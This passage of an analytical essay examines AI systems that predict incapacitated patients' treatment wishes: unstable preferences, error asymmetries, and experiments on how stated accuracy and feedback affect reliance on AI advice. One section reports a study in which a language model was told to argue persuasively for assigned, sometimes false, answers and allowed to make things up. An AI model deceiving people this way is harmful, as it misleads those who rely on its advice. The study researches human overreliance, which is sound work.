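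The answers also depend heavily on the situation people have in mind. In the same survey, 92.2% of respondents said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought they were very unlikely to regain mental capacity. A program that printed "refuses" for everybody would score 92% on that question, more than any of the AI systems scored on the question they were tested on. Many respondents must have wanted resuscitation in the first situation and no life-prolonging treatment in the second. Those wishes are consistent, but they mean that an accurate prediction of the first answer may be a poor guide once the patient has suffered brain damage.

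*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review, similarly found that most older patients with several chronic illnesses would accept resuscitation or ventilation, or continue dialysis, in their actual state of health. Fewer would do so when asked to imagine being terminally ill or dependent. People who reach that state may find it more bearable than they had imagined. If so, a predictor trained on answers about the imagined state would recommend too little treatment.

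Preferences also change over time. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of these, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis often accompanied changes in preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

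That last result is partly due to the number of times people were asked, because a person who answers seven times has more opportunities to change than one who answers twice. The "at least once" measure also counts a patient who wavers once and returns to her first answer, though a prediction based on that answer would still be right. Still, the review shows that the older belief in stable preferences came largely from studies that asked only twice, a short time apart.

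Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Of these, 86% gave a stable rating to the importance of being comfortable, but only 61% did so for extending life. A prediction about resuscitation or dialysis depends on how much a patient wants to extend her life, which was the least stable of the six preferences in the study.

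Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable. This puts a limit on what a predictor can achieve. Let a be a system's accuracy against the answers that people gave when they were well, and let s be the share of people whose answer to a yes-or-no question is still the same when the treatment becomes necessary. If changes of mind are unrelated to the system's errors, the prediction fits the later wish with probability

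as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

The second term covers patients whose old answer the system got wrong and who then changed to the answer it had predicted. With s = 70%, a system that correctly predicts 85% of the old answers correctly predicts 64% of the later wishes. A system that predicted every old answer correctly would be correct for 70% of the later wishes.

Developers could raise this ceiling if the changes follow a pattern. If most people want less treatment as they become more dependent, a model can learn that, as long as the training questions specify the patient's condition. Changes that come from passing despair or a misunderstood prognosis are much harder to predict. Surrogates face the same difficulty because they also draw on what the patient said in the past. A predictor could therefore remain more accurate than Mrs. Doyle's son even if both were right less often than their test results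 suggest. Earp and colleagues want people to make this comparison between predictor and surrogate.

Earp and colleagues suggest a better test, which would study people shortly before they lose capacity. The system would use only earlier data, and researchers would compare its prediction with what the patient says just before the loss and, where possible, after recovery. They acknowledge that even a patient's answer after recovery doesn't settle whether the prediction was right. A woman who has survived weeks on a ventilator may be glad of it, but that doesn't establish what she would have said on the day she was admitted.

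### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose none of these problems exists and every patient's true wish is known. Of 1,000 invented patients, 700 want resuscitation and 300 refuse it, and a system correctly describes the wishes of 80% of each group.

| | Patient wants resuscitation | Patient refuses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System outputs "wants" | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| System outputs "refuses" | 140 | 240 | 380 |
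| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 800 of the 1,000 patients (560 who want resuscitation and 240 who refuse it), so the developers can truthfully state an accuracy of 80%. But a physician sees the output for one patient, and the chance that it is wrong depends on which output it is. If it is "wants", the chance is 60/620, or 10%. If it is "refuses", the chance is 140/380, or 37%. The system misclassifies 20% of each group, but the group that wants resuscitation is more than twice as large, so more of the errors are "refuses" outputs.

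Wrongly marking a patient "refuses" is the more likely mistake and also the fatal one, which Ahmad would weight more heavily. Many of the 140 patients wrongly marked this way would have died anyway, because resuscitation seldom works, but they lose whatever chance they had. The 60 who face an unwanted resuscitation can also suffer badly, because the procedure can be brutal and can cause brain damage.

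A program that always printed "wants" would be right 70% of the time, 10 points less often than the system. Compared with that program, the system spares 240 of every 1,000 patients an unwanted resuscitation but denies resuscitation to 140 who wanted it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly withholding resuscitation is c times as bad as wrongly attempting it, the system's mistakes add up to 140c + 60, and the program's add up to 300. The system does less harm only if c is below about 1.7. Anyone who thinks that wrongly letting a patient die is twice as bad as wrongly trying to save her would have reason to prefer the program that always prints "wants", despite its lower accuracy.

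Another system could have the same 80% accuracy but make very different errors. Suppose it is right about 95% of the patients who want resuscitation and 45% of those who refuse. It is right about 665 + 135 = 800 patients, but it wrongly outputs "refuses" for only 35, a quarter as many as the first system. A hospital that compared only their stated accuracy would have no reason to prefer either system.

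The share of predicted refusals that are wrong also depends on which patients the hospital uses the system for. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reported a survey in which 80% of respondents wanted to be resuscitated. Among 1,000 patients with those views, if the first system is still right about 80% of each group, it outputs "refuses" for 160 of the 800 who want resuscitation and 160 of the 200 who don't, so half of its predicted refusals are wrong. *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* found that 54.6% of the Swiss professionals surveyed would refuse resuscitation for themselves. Among patients with their views, the stated accuracy would still be 80%, but only about 17% of the predicted refusals would be wrong.

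Mrs. Doyle's screen predicts a refusal, so the relevant figure is how often predicted refusals are wrong. Suppose 70% of people in the test wanted dialysis, and the system was right about 85% of those who wanted it and 85% of those who didn't. Then 29% of its predicted refusals would have been wrong, almost twice the 15% that a reader would infer from the accuracy figure in small type. If the 75% shown above that figure is well calibrated, it already allows for such errors, and the system's 85% accuracy for other people is no reason to raise it.

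## Whether a stated accuracy figure changes how much people rely on AI

People follow an AI system more often when they read that it is highly accurate, but the effect is modest and has appeared mainly with stated accuracies of 90% or more. The fullest evidence comes from three experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The subjects were not physicians, but they had to predict what another person wanted, which is closer to the task Mrs. Doyle's physician faces than the tasks in most medical experiments are.

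### Predicting a second date

The cases came from real speed-dating events, where each participant had recorded whether they wanted to see their date again. The researchers recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each case, a subject read the participant's age, race and field of study, how much the participant valued six qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and how the participant had rated the date on each quality. The subject predicted yes or no, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The participant's recorded answer counted as the correct one.

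Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matched the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose a physician sees 20 predictions, agrees with 14 at once, and switches to the AI's answer in two of the other six. Her agreement fraction is 16/20, or 80%, and her switch fraction is 2/6, or 33%. The agreement fraction makes her look very reliant, but it includes the 14 cases where she already agreed, so the switch fraction is a better measure of the AI's influence on her. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

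The first experiment had 1,994 subjects, each of whom predicted the outcomes of the same 40 speed dates. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test, and they saw a reminder with every prediction. These figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on a separate set of 500 participants. All four models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure alone.

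Subjects got no feedback on individual cases. After the first 20 cases, they saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%, and then did the other 20.

Before that screen appeared, subjects who had read a high figure switched to the model's answer more often. The size of the effect was η² = 0.061. This measure, eta squared, is the share of all the variation among subjects that goes with the group they were in:

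η² = variation between group averages / total variation.

The stated accuracy figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After the feedback screen, it accounted for 1.4% (η² = 0.014). Because η² is based on squared differences, this drop of about three quarters means the gaps between groups shrank by about half. The square root of η², which is the spread of the group averages relative to the spread of individuals, fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

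The effect was also uneven. Before feedback, subjects who had read an accuracy figure of 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure. Almost all the clear differences were between these three groups and the two that had read 90% or 95%. In a summary of the results, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) gives the agreement fraction as about 75% for people with no figure and only about 80% for those who had read 90% or 95%. When people with no figure disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time.

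That is much less than the figures justified. Suppose a subject is right 60% of the time without help, which is roughly how well people do on this task. By the earlier formula for a predictor and a surrogate who disagree, a model with 70% accuracy would be right in 61% of their disagreements, and a model with 90% accuracy in 86%. Someone who believed either figure, and had no other way of telling who was right, would have done best to switch every time, but hardly anyone treated 70% as a reason to switch more.

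### After people learn the model's score

In a second experiment, with 757 new subjects, Yin and colleagues chose cases on which the model was right either 55% or 100% of the time. In each version, some subjects read that the model's accuracy was 60% and others that it was 90%. Before feedback, the higher figure led to more switching in both versions. After feedback, it still made a clear difference among subjects who had learned that the model got everything right, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference among those who had learned that it scored 55%.

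Subjects who stopped believing the 90% figure had good reason to, because a model with that accuracy would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right only about once in 17,000 attempts. Subjects who read the 60% figure and saw the model get all 20 right also had strong evidence against it, since a model with that accuracy would do so only about once in 27,000 attempts. Yet they still followed the perfect model less than subjects who had read 90%. People seem to discount a high stated accuracy after a poor result more than they discount a low one after a perfect result. The two versions used different cases, so this contrast is only suggestive.

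The third experiment, with 1,042 subjects, directly compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy. Subjects had read that the model's accuracy was either 50% or 90%. Its predictions for the first 20 cases were right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. For the last 20, every group saw identical predictions. Subjects who had seen the model do better followed it more often in these later cases, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure also affected how often subjects followed the model, even among those who had seen it score 55%.

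This seems to contradict the second experiment, in which the stated figure stopped mattering after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues point out that the gap between the stated figures was wider in the third experiment (50% against 90%, rather than 60% against 90%) and so easier to detect. Subjects may also have taken the 50% figure to mean that the model was useless, since a coin toss is that accurate on a yes-or-no question, and a score of 55% would have confirmed this. The second experiment is better read as evidence that a poor score greatly weakens the effect of the stated figure rather than removing it.

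Yin and colleagues then tested which comparison led people to change how much they relied on the model. If subjects were comparing the model's score with its stated accuracy, those who had read 90% or 95% and then seen 80% should have lost trust, but on average their agreement with the model went up. If they were comparing the stated accuracy with their own score, those who beat the stated figure should have relied on the model less. The researchers checked this in 176 people who had read 60% or 70% and scored above that figure but below the model's 80%. They too tended to switch to the model's answer more often afterwards.

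The best-fitting explanation was that people compared their own score with the model's and relied on the model more if it had scored higher. Only 68 of the 1,994 subjects in the first experiment did at least as well as the model. The one exception to this pattern was when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% scored only 55%. People who had done even worse did not start switching more, possibly because they felt misled.

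Yin and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and every subject saw the feedback screen, so some of the increase could have come from tiredness or from getting used to the model. If they are right, people were influenced most by comparing the model's accuracy with their own. Mrs. Doyle's physician has the stated figure and an opinion of her own judgment, but she will probably never have scores for how accurate the system is for her own patients or how accurately she guesses what they want.

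### Two percentages on one screen

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied almost the same combination as the 75% and the 85% on Mrs. Doyle's screen. They gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task and showed them, with each prediction, the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and its *confidence*, which is its estimate of the chance that the prediction was correct. Some subjects saw only confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. After 20 cases, subjects learned that the model had been right 55% or 95% of the time.

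The researchers recorded whether subjects switched and asked them after each case how likely the model was to be right. The table gives the effects for the last 20 cases as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What differed between groups | Belief that the prediction was right | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
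|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (high or low) | 0.56 | no effect found | no effect found |
| Stated accuracy (90% or 60%) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, possibly zero |
| Observed accuracy (95% or 55%) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people rate a prediction as more likely to be right, but did not make them more likely to follow it. Stated accuracy affected those ratings less, but had a small but real effect on how often people followed the model. Even before feedback, when people had the least other evidence of the model's accuracy, the stated figure had limited influence. Among people whose model later scored 55%, those told it was 90% accurate switched to its answer in about 5.5 more of every 100 disagreements than those told it was 60% accurate.

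Rechkemmer and Yin also found that, after feedback, a high stated accuracy increased switching mainly when the model had performed well. This supports the pattern in the second 2019 experiment, and in their study all the subjects judged the same predictions.

If physicians react the same way, the 85% accuracy figure in small type will affect their decisions more than the 75% figure about the patient. That would be a mistake if the 75% is well calibrated, because the 85% is then no reason to revise it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suspect that the confidence score worked as an anchor. Subjects read it as a number between 0 and 1 just before giving their own belief on the same scale.

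However, the design may have understated the importance of confidence. No participant saw a score of 0.55 for one case and 0.98 for the next, and people often notice a number only when it changes. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment in which people did follow a model more when its confidence was high. A physician who had seen predictions of 97% for other patients might well hesitate over a prediction of 75% for Mrs. Doyle.

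### Accuracy figures below 90%

The published accuracies of preference predictors, about 70% to 87%, mostly fall between the levels that Yin and colleagues tested. A study by He and colleagues used a figure in that range, 75%, to test whether people ignore stated accuracies because they don't understand them. The study asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications and let them revise each decision after seeing an AI system's advice. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw that the system was 75% accurate, and a third saw the 75% figure with an analogy. The third group read that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

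Stating an accuracy of 75% made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer, with or without an analogy. This fits the 2019 results, in which stating 70% had about the same effect as giving no figure. But the study that stated 75% was only large enough to detect a moderate effect, about the size of the one Yin and colleagues found across their whole range from no figure to 95%, so it may have missed a smaller one.

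The analogies seem to have made people's decisions somewhat worse. People who saw an analogy made the right decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the percentage and 54% for those who saw neither. Some said they knew nothing about French trains, and one person thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. Fourteen of the 57 people who disliked the analogies said the percentage was already clear enough. A second study, in which 248 people each saw several analogies, also found that the analogies did not help people rely on the system appropriately.

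Poor understanding of percentages therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Skill with numbers made no significant difference either. He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own judgment. Participants averaged 52%, but would have scored 70% if they had copied the system in all ten cases. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their own ability, so this explanation is still a guess. It would also explain why subjects in the speed-dating experiments switched so rarely until they saw their own scores.

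A stated accuracy figure can also make people rely on a system less than they would without one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians and to classify pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy, according to which of two colours predominated. An AI system labelled each of the first 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all with the same 40/60 mix of colours. Some students had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, some that 20% were wrong, and some had read neither.

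With the AI's help, students who were given no accuracy figure misclassified 29% of the pictures that the AI had got wrong. The error rate was 20% among those who had read "80% correct" and 13% among those who had read "20% wrong". The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group with no figure, in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The difference between the two wordings could easily be chance, so the data do not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy. They also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted less of an AI's advice if they had seen its accuracy or error rate.

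In the speed-dating experiment, people who saw no accuracy figure behaved as if the model were mediocre, while Vicente and Matute's students who saw no figure behaved as if the AI were better than 80% accurate. The settings probably explain the difference. The students had read that the system was there to help doctors and could see that most of its labels were right, while the speed-dating participants had no such reassurance. A stated figure replaces what people would otherwise assume, so the same 80% can raise reliance in one setting and lower it in another.

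In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians received AI classifications without any information about how the system had been tested. The researchers thought the participants had probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. If Mrs. Doyle's physician would assume the same about anything on a hospital screen, printing "85%" under the prediction might make the physician more cautious.

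### From speed dating to the ward

Few such experiments have studied clinicians. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, published up to May 2025. They mention only one finding about disclosing a system's performance figures. Disclosure increased clinicians' trust, but this doesn't show that they followed the system more. Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues have since studied reliance in a randomised experiment in which trainee general practitioners diagnosed skin disease with AI help.

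Trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The 121 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each participant judged whether patients had strep throat from a photograph and a list of symptoms. For four patients they also had the Centor score, a familiar checklist that gives the likelihood of infection, and for another four they had an AI system's prediction.

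One group of 39 clinicians also saw how the AI had supposedly performed in testing. The screen showed its *sensitivity* (the share of infected patients it detects), its *specificity* (the share of uninfected patients it clears), and how often its positive and negative results are correct, next to the same figures for a standard throat test. These figures are more informative than a single accuracy figure because they separate missed infections from false positives. These clinicians agreed with the AI in 69% of cases and with the Centor score in 42%. Yet they rated their trust in the AI lower, at 4.65 against 4.95 on a seven-point scale, and for patients without strep they asked for a confirmatory test more often, in 45% of cases against 30%.

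The study can't establish that performance figures make clinicians follow a system they distrust, because no group saw the AI's predictions without supporting information. Two other groups saw explanations or similar cases instead of performance figures, and their agreement with the AI, at 63% and 76%, did not differ significantly from the 69% in the group that saw the figures. The Centor score was also a weak alternative to the AI, since it put the likelihood of infection at no more than 17% even for patients who had strep, whereas the AI displayed "positive". The AI was right every time, so the study doesn't show how the figures would affect clinicians' reliance on it when it was wrong.

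The most important difference from Mrs. Doyle's case is that clinicians could request a confirmatory test. A clinician who half trusts a strep prediction can follow it for now and order a swab. No test can confirm a patient's wish about dialysis, so a physician who half trusts a prediction about it might consult more relatives or disregard the prediction.

Medical training may make people harder to influence. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies on the subject. In five, experts agreed with AI less often than non-experts did, and the other five showed no clear difference. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists classified skin conditions with 63% accuracy alone and 65% after seeing an AI's advice. They mostly kept their own answers, and they followed correct advice less often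 than a sample of laypeople had.

But dermatologists are experts on skin, while physicians, as Shalowitz and colleagues reported, are worse than relatives at predicting what patients want. A physician who knows this may be influenced by the stated figure about as easily as Yin's subjects, who had no special knowledge of dating. One who thinks experience has taught her what patients want may resist the figure, as dermatologists would. The results from lay people may apply more directly to Mrs. Doyle's son, who can read the same screen.

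Yin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold when the stakes are especially high, such as for "doctors making life-or-death decisions". They varied the stakes in their first experiment by paying half the subjects ten cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, which made no detectable difference to their reliance. But nobody could gain more than $4, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that may end a life. Higher stakes could make a physician examine the figure more sceptically or, as Starke and Jox expect, make her more eager to let the system decide.

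High stakes also change what counts as a sensible response to the figure. In the speed-dating task, a wrong yes and a wrong no were equally bad, so a subject who believed the model was more accurate than he was had no good reason to reject its answer. A physician has a good reason if one mistake is worse than the other. If her threshold for withholding dialysis is 80%, as in the earlier example, she could fully believe both numbers on Mrs. Doyle's screen and still start dialysis. In an experiment that measured only her switch fraction, she would appear to have ignored the AI.

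## Whether experience can correct the stated figure when the patient cannot answer

People soon learn how far to trust a system if they see the right answer after every case. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, asked 30 people to act as inspectors in an imaginary glass factory. A warning light marked each glass as good or faulty, the inspector decided whether to pass it or examine it, and the screen then showed its true condition. Each inspector judged 30 glasses with each of seven warning lights, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. After five glasses, average trust was already higher for each more accurate light, and it had settled by about the 25th glass.

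In the speed-dating experiments, too, a single screen of results removed much of the stated figure's influence. A physician who saw 25 answers might therefore pay little attention to the 85% in small type on Mrs. Doyle's screen. But patients like Mrs. Doyle rarely answer, and recent experiments suggest that people who don't see the answers learn very little about an AI adviser from using it.

### Five conversations with an adviser

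Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, usually a language model. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

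The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side. The table shows the results for the AI adviser.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
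|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, each participant felt very unsure about the fifth question, so it took little to change their mind. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, the first experiment is discouraging, because 61% of students followed an adviser they had just seen get four out of four questions wrong. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, the adviser's record made no difference.

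The researchers had run those two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in some other way. In the third experiment, they randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback. They also made persuasion harder by using, for the fifth conversation, the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so the experiment shows only that people without feedback failed to tell the bad adviser from the good one, not that they preferred the bad one.

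The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because these people let a previously reliable adviser talk them out of a correct answer. In the third experiment, the adviser argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation whatever its record. Among people who had never seen an equally reliable adviser's successes confirmed, only 38% gave way. Feedback taught people how much to rely on the adviser in general, but it didn't help them notice when a good adviser was wrong. A physician who learned that a predictor had been right about her last four patients might be more likely to follow its next mistake.

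People without feedback did notice some errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer false statements. Yet they were equally willing to follow either adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a physician might dismiss a prediction that a devout Jehovah's Witness would accept a blood transfusion, and still trust the system about the next patient.

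Whether people noticed an error also depended on what they knew about the question. In the combined results of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to give way to a true argument than to a false one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% sure. A physician who has known Mrs. Doyle for nine days, all while she was unconscious, is probably closer to the people who were 50% sure.

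Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer, which is more like the line on Mrs. Doyle's screen than a conversation is. These messages persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the pattern was the same. With feedback, 25% followed the adviser that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The failure to learn without feedback therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model's skill in conversation.

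In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. They were not told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the AI deferred to it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human. By the fifth, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90%, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers often gave poor reasons for correct answers, which may be why a good record made them little more persuasive.

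Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people see errors confirmed. If physicians are similar, they would trust a new predictor a good deal from the start, and without feedback that trust would be unlikely to fall.

The experiments differ from hospital practice in several ways, however. Participants earned nothing for being right, and they had only five short conversations with the adviser, whereas a physician might use a predictor for years. The adviser was also trying to persuade them, which a preference predictor need not do. Participants saw a warning that the adviser might not always be correct, but no accuracy figure. The results therefore can't show how long a printed accuracy figure of 85% would keep influencing physicians, but they do make it doubtful that a physician would discover without help that the figure was wrong.

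### Why the answers rarely come

Even a physician who wants to check every prediction may be unable to. Mrs. Doyle left no record of her views on dialysis and cannot give them now. If she dies without it, nobody can ask her afterwards, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her answer. Earp and colleagues list these four obstacles and conclude that no method of predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes can be validated to everyone's satisfaction. They still urge clinicians to ask such patients about their present attitudes, if the patients can express any, because these may be clues to what they wanted before losing capacity.

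Earp and colleagues stress that the difficulty of confirming a prediction comes from the patient's incapacity and not from the software. Her son's guess is as hard to confirm as the AI's, and so is a judgment about her best interests. But the AI raises a further problem because, unlike her son, it displays an accuracy figure, 85%, and nothing that happens on the ward is likely to contradict that figure.

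Starke and Jox note that a diagnostic program's answer can later turn out to be right or wrong. But when a physician withholds dialysis based on a prediction that the patient would not want it, the patient dies of kidney failure whether or not the prediction was right, so the physician cannot tell from the outcome.

### What twenty checks would change

A simple formula shows how much a few answers could do. Let s be the stated accuracy, and let m be the weight the physician gives it, measured in cases. A weight of 50 means that she treats the figure as if she had already watched the system handle 50 patients. If she then checks n predictions and finds k of them correct, her new estimate of its accuracy is

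estimate = (m·s + k)/(m + n).

The numerator adds the correct predictions she credited to the system in advance to those she has seen, and the denominator counts all the cases, imagined and observed. With a stated accuracy of 90% and a weight of 50, she starts with 45 imagined successes. If only 11 of 20 checked predictions are correct, her estimate is (45 + 11)/(50 + 20) = 56/70, or 80%. That is 10 percentage points below the 90% she read and 25 above the 55% she saw.

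How far she should move her estimate depends on m. The same 20 checks would bring it down to 62% with a weight of 5, but leave it at about 89% with a weight of 500. A large test doesn't automatically justify a large weight, because the people in it may have been unlike her patients.

With no checked cases, n and k are both zero and the formula reduces to m·s/m, which is s. The estimate stays at 90% whether the weight m is 5 or 500. A sceptical physician and a credulous one would differ in how readily they revise that estimate, but without observations both would keep it.

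Checks would also come slowly. If one patient in ten can later say what she would have wanted, 20 checks take about 200 patients. A physician who used the predictor once a week would need almost four years, and the developers might well have replaced the model by then. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 before their fourth experiment because the older model was no longer available. Even 20 checks could mislead by chance. A system with 75% accuracy would get 17 or more of 20 right over a fifth of the time, which could appear to confirm a stated 85%.

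These 20 patients would not be a representative sample either, because they must have survived and regained the ability to answer. Younger and stronger patients would be over-represented, and above all those who received treatment. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes the same gap in college admissions, where a college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

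This selection can make a poor system look good. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a system with 80% accuracy predicted that 620 wanted resuscitation, correctly for 560. Suppose all 1,000 patients' hearts stop, physicians follow every prediction, and everyone who isn't resuscitated dies. The only people left to ask are survivors from the 620. If survival is unrelated to what they wanted, about 90% of them (560/620) will confirm the prediction.

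A physician who had read a stated accuracy of 90% would then find the system correct in about 18 of 20 checks, and her estimate would be (45 + 18)/70, which is still 90%. Her experience would seem to confirm a figure that was ten points too high. More than a third of the predicted refusals would be wrong, but none of those patients would be alive to say so. The survivors' answers might make the system look even more accurate, since some people who would have refused resuscitation may be glad afterwards that they had it.

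A wrong prediction that a patient would refuse treatment can be discovered only if somebody overrides it. Mrs. Doyle's son might insist on dialysis, for example, and she might wake up and thank him. But families and physicians probably override a prediction most often when they already have evidence against it, so those cases would make the system look less accurate than it is. Another group of patients would make it look too accurate, and the physician would have no obvious way to combine the two.

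### Agreement in place of answers

Without answers, people tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. This can be sensible. If a physician is right with probability a, a predictor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, the chance that they agree about a yes-or-no wish is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong. As long as the physician is right more than half the time, a more accurate predictor will agree with her more often.

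*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) tested whether people can learn in this way. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. Volunteers were right about 71% of the time. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%, and each gave advice about 100 times. Volunteers who never learned the correct answers were still influenced more by the more accurate advisers. By the formula, the more accurate advisers would have agreed with volunteers in about 63% of cases, and the less accurate ones in about 54%.

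Pescetelli and Yeung think people also consider their own confidence. An adviser who contradicts you is probably wrong if you are certain, but may be right if you are guessing. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that this kind of learning was impossible. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and the participant was confidently right about two of the questions and confidently wrong about the other two. That may partly explain why their students learned nothing useful without feedback, while the Oxford volunteers did.

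A physician who is poor at predicting wishes would learn little from whether a predictor agrees with her. If she guesses right 60% of the time, a predictor with 90% accuracy would agree with her in 58% of cases, and one with 70% accuracy in 54%. She would need about 600 patients to tell the two predictors apart with any confidence. Asking relatives afterwards would help only a little. If a relative is right 68% of the time, the usual figure for surrogates, a predictor with 90% accuracy would appear right in only 64% of cases.

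Worse, a physician who judges a system by how often it agrees with her gives it credit for sharing her mistakes. A program that always repeated her own guess would agree with her every time and be right 60% of the time, while the predictor with 90% accuracy would disagree with her in 42% of cases. If she counted each agreement as a correct prediction, then after 20 patients her estimate of the program's accuracy would rise from 90% to 93%, and her estimate of the predictor's would fall from 90% to about 81%.

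Volunteers made this mistake in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, which tested another 46 people. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the volunteer in 60% of cases, and another was right 60% of the time but agreed in 80%. The second agreed slightly more often when the volunteer was wrong than when the volunteer was right, so its agreement should have made people less confident. Volunteers who never saw the correct answers gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far these volunteers revised their answers, but less than agreement did. Even volunteers who heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong placed somewhat more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often.

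Lu and Yin found the same tendency in the speed-dating task. Their first experiment had 301 subjects and three models, each correct in about 70% of the first 20 cases. They chose cases that most people felt sure about, and set the predictions to match the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the model. Subjects were not shown the correct answers. They then judged ten harder cases, for which all three models made identical predictions.

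People who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, with a moderate effect (d = 0.49). They also followed the model more when it was wrong and believed it was more accurate and competent, although the three models had performed equally well.

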